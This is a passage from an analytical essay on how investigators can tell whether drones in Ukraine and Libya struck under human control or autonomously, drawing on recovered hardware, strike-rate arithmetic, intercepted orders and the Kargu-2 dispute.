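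A drone's movements can also suggest human control. The manufacturer of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian munition, said one had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar's institute that the manoeuvres were more consistent with a human pilot than with autonomous guidance. This is an expert opinion about one video, and such opinions will be harder to form if software begins to fly drones more as a person would.

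### The minimum number of operators

Counting attacks gives a firmer result because it requires only arithmetic. Suppose that a unit carries out 120 strikes in 10 minutes, and the state claims that a person spent at least 20 seconds deciding on each one during that time. The number of people it needed is at least

120 × 20 / 600 = 4.

These four people would have to decide without a pause between strikes. If prisoners, captured rosters or intercepted voices show that the unit had only three operators, the claim is false, because three people would have had at most 15 seconds per strike on average. The average can also understate how many people were needed. If half of the strikes came in a single minute and nobody could have considered them earlier, that minute would have required 20 people.

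The state can avoid the bound by changing its claim. It might say that five seconds was enough, in which case one person could have decided on all 120 strikes, and the dispute would be about how long the checks take. It might say that operators approved the targets an hour beforehand, or that they approved groups of drones together. If the 120 strikes hit 30 buildings and each building needed one decision, one person would again be enough. Outsiders can therefore use the calculation to refute the state's claim only if the state has specified what each person approved and when.

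The bound can't show that anyone approved the strikes individually. If the unit had 40 operators, each strike could have received 200 seconds of attention, but the operators might have approved every strike without reviewing it or watched while the software attacked on its own.

The size of a group of drones is also weak evidence of autonomy on its own. Kallenborn notes that hundreds of drones can fly at once along satellite-navigation routes that people programmed in advance. He finds it more informative when a large group changes its behaviour in response to events. Bondar reports that V2Us, Russian drones that fly in groups of six or seven, take evasive action and regroup when air defences destroy one of them. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that they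 selected the target themselves. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months had modems for mobile networks, so a person could have redirected the group.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

The V2U's modem shows why it is hard to tell from a drone's parts who controlled it. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that the V2U could search for and select targets itself, but that a pilot could also fly it over a mobile connection. The same drone could therefore have made some attacks under human control and others autonomously. Its SIM card came from a Ukrainian mobile operator, whose network records Russia could neither withhold nor edit. Those records might show whether the drone was sending enough data for live video when it attacked.

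According to Bondar, V2U drones from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system. This is much stronger evidence, because nobody could have approved or stopped an attack by radio after launch.

An onboard AI computer is weaker evidence, because software can use it to recognise a target or only to follow one a person has chosen. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to AI and video, in a new version of the Shahed attack drone (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). UNITED24 Media describes an upgraded Shahed with both a Jetson computer and a video encoder, possibly for sending live pictures to an operator.

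Kallenborn agrees that an AI chip is not conclusive evidence of autonomy, but regards the absence of one as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That holds for drones that recognise lorries in video, but not for every autonomous weapon, since one that homes in on radar signals can work with simpler electronics. Kallenborn himself points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets.

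The most detailed forensic case so far is the attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian experts and officials said its software was then supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student.

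Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone was one of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined. The Jetson computers on board were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying which kinds of objects to attack.

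The missing antennas and the target code are better evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia computer, which Bondar told Kramer "is the best proof". A drone whose pilot had picked the target could carry the same computer. Radio silence is useful evidence but has other explanations. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a Molniya that a pilot controls through an optical fibre, which would be just as silent. A silent drone could also carry a receiver for a stop command. Investigators therefore need to examine the wreckage for a receiver or a fibre connection as well as listen for signals.

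Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials. Journalists saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed their computers, which Nvidia identified as its own. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the published photographs don't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The independent checks therefore confirmed what hardware two similar drones contained, but not what was in the code or how the fatal drone was equipped.

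Similar drones are a reasonable guide, but Russia makes several versions of the Molniya. If investigators examined a random sample of 20 drones and found no receiver in any of them, up to 14 per cent of the fleet could still have one, by the same calculation as for seeded errors. But recovered drones are not a random sample, because drones that crash or fail to explode may differ from the rest.

### What forensics reveals about the decision

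The Zaporizhzhia evidence, if it is accurate, shows that nobody could have stopped the drone on its approach. A commander may still have deliberated before launch, perhaps spending a day on the plan, and the terrain images are evidence that somebody at least chose the route. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in an interview quoted by Gwara Media (2026) that a person can give such a drone a direction and a type of object to look for, such as the first warehouse it sees. Giving those instructions is a decision made in advance, though it could be a very careless one.

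Investigators of the petrol station attack would want to know whether the planner realised that the route passed an apartment building, asked who would be nearby, and had a military reason for the attack. If the stored images show the building, the planner had access to that information but may not have looked at it. The software's choice of propane tanks as a target explains little about the three deaths, because the drone never reached the tanks. The three people died because someone decided to send the drone to that place and it failed to clear a wall.

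Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A recovered drone can provide some of the missing evidence if its memory survives, but that memory is unlikely to contain the discussion that led to the launch.

Evidence of remote control is equally limited. A working video link shows that a picture could have reached an operator, but the operator might have been looking at another screen. In the Lancet attacks that Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where staff select a target and send its coordinates and image to the munition. An outsider who intercepted the transmission would know that the target came from the ground station, but not whether an analyst had studied the video or accepted a software label within two seconds.

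### Orders, training and published policy

Intercepted conversations can reveal more about people's reasons than wreckage can. If an officer says "send it, there are only soldiers at the depot", investigators can compare that stated belief with images of the depot. An order to approve everything on a list is evidence against deliberation. However, the state that intercepts a conversation is often an enemy of the speakers' state, and may publish only the damaging part or keep the recording secret to protect its methods. Armed forces also transmit false orders to mislead listeners.

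Training materials show what an armed force expects its operators to do. If a course teaches crews to launch a drone and immediately prepare the next one, the crews probably don't supervise the first. Bondar's institute followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and checked its findings by interviewing Ukrainian soldiers. It also drew on an interview with a Lancet operator, who said he could activate an AI feature called "Ira" in the final phase and that it "takes over and does the job". His account suggests that the software completes an attack that a person started, although other units may work differently.

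Companies' public claims are less reliable because companies have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that anyone has used them in combat. Published policy can show what a state permits and what it is willing to admit, but a unit may ignore the policy. Some states publish very little. Russia's draft law on AI, which its government put forward in March 2026, exempts defence and security.

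### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A dispute over a Turkish drone in Libya shows how little outsiders can establish from statements alone. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's statement that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions.

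The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". A drone that does not require a connection may still have one, so the panel's statement does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected a target by itself during the offensive. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone, while Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the panel implied that they probably had. According to Utrecht University, these few lines are the panel's only reference to autonomous use.

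Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, denied the allegation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that in the Turkish system "issuing the final order works very clearly". He was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedures, whereas the panel was describing a Turkish-backed offensive by Libyan forces. Both accounts could also be true if the final order was a person's order to launch and the drone then found its own target.

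Nobody disputes that the technology exists. Kallenborn reports that Demir acknowledged Turkish platforms could use it, and The Independent cites the manufacturer's description of a drone that selects and engages targets using machine learning. People disagree about what happened in particular attacks, and the panel's sources were confidential. Even an intact Kargu-2 might not settle the disagreement if the drone could operate both with and without a pilot. Investigators would need its flight log, a recording of its radio traffic, or a witness who had been at the controls.

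### Self-destruction, encryption and deception

The autonomous Molniya has a separate circuit that detonates it when someone opens the top cover, according to Beskrestnov. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia still recovered largely intact drones, because some failed to explode. An armed force that launches many cheap drones can't easily keep all of them out of investigators' hands. If only one in 20 came down intact enough to examine, 60 launches would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one such drone. These drones help investigators learn what the type can do, but to examine a particular strike, they most need the drone that exploded.

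Encryption would have hidden the terrain images and target code, and Russia can add it now that Ukraine has revealed what it was able to read. Investigators could still see that a drone had no receiver and time its reactions, but they would lose the best evidence of what somebody told it to attack.

Deception is harder to rule out. A state could make an autonomous drone appear to have a pilot by fitting an antenna and receiver that have no connection to the flight computer. If enough of the drone survives, investigators can trace the wiring and test whether the computer responds to commands. The state that was attacked can also deceive, for instance by removing a modem before journalists arrive. Independent specialists should therefore photograph the wreckage where it fell and copy its memory before anyone else handles it. Kallenborn mentions that Conflict Armament Research, an organisation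 that traces weapon components, already does this kind of hardware forensics.

Defenders may also be able to test a drone's behaviour from outside. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If drones repeatedly missed covered tanks that any pilot would recognise but hit uncovered ones, that would suggest software was choosing the aim point. The test would need many attacks, because a pilot with a blurred picture could make the same mistake. It would also have to exclude drones whose pilot had locked onto a tank before the sheeting confused the guidance.
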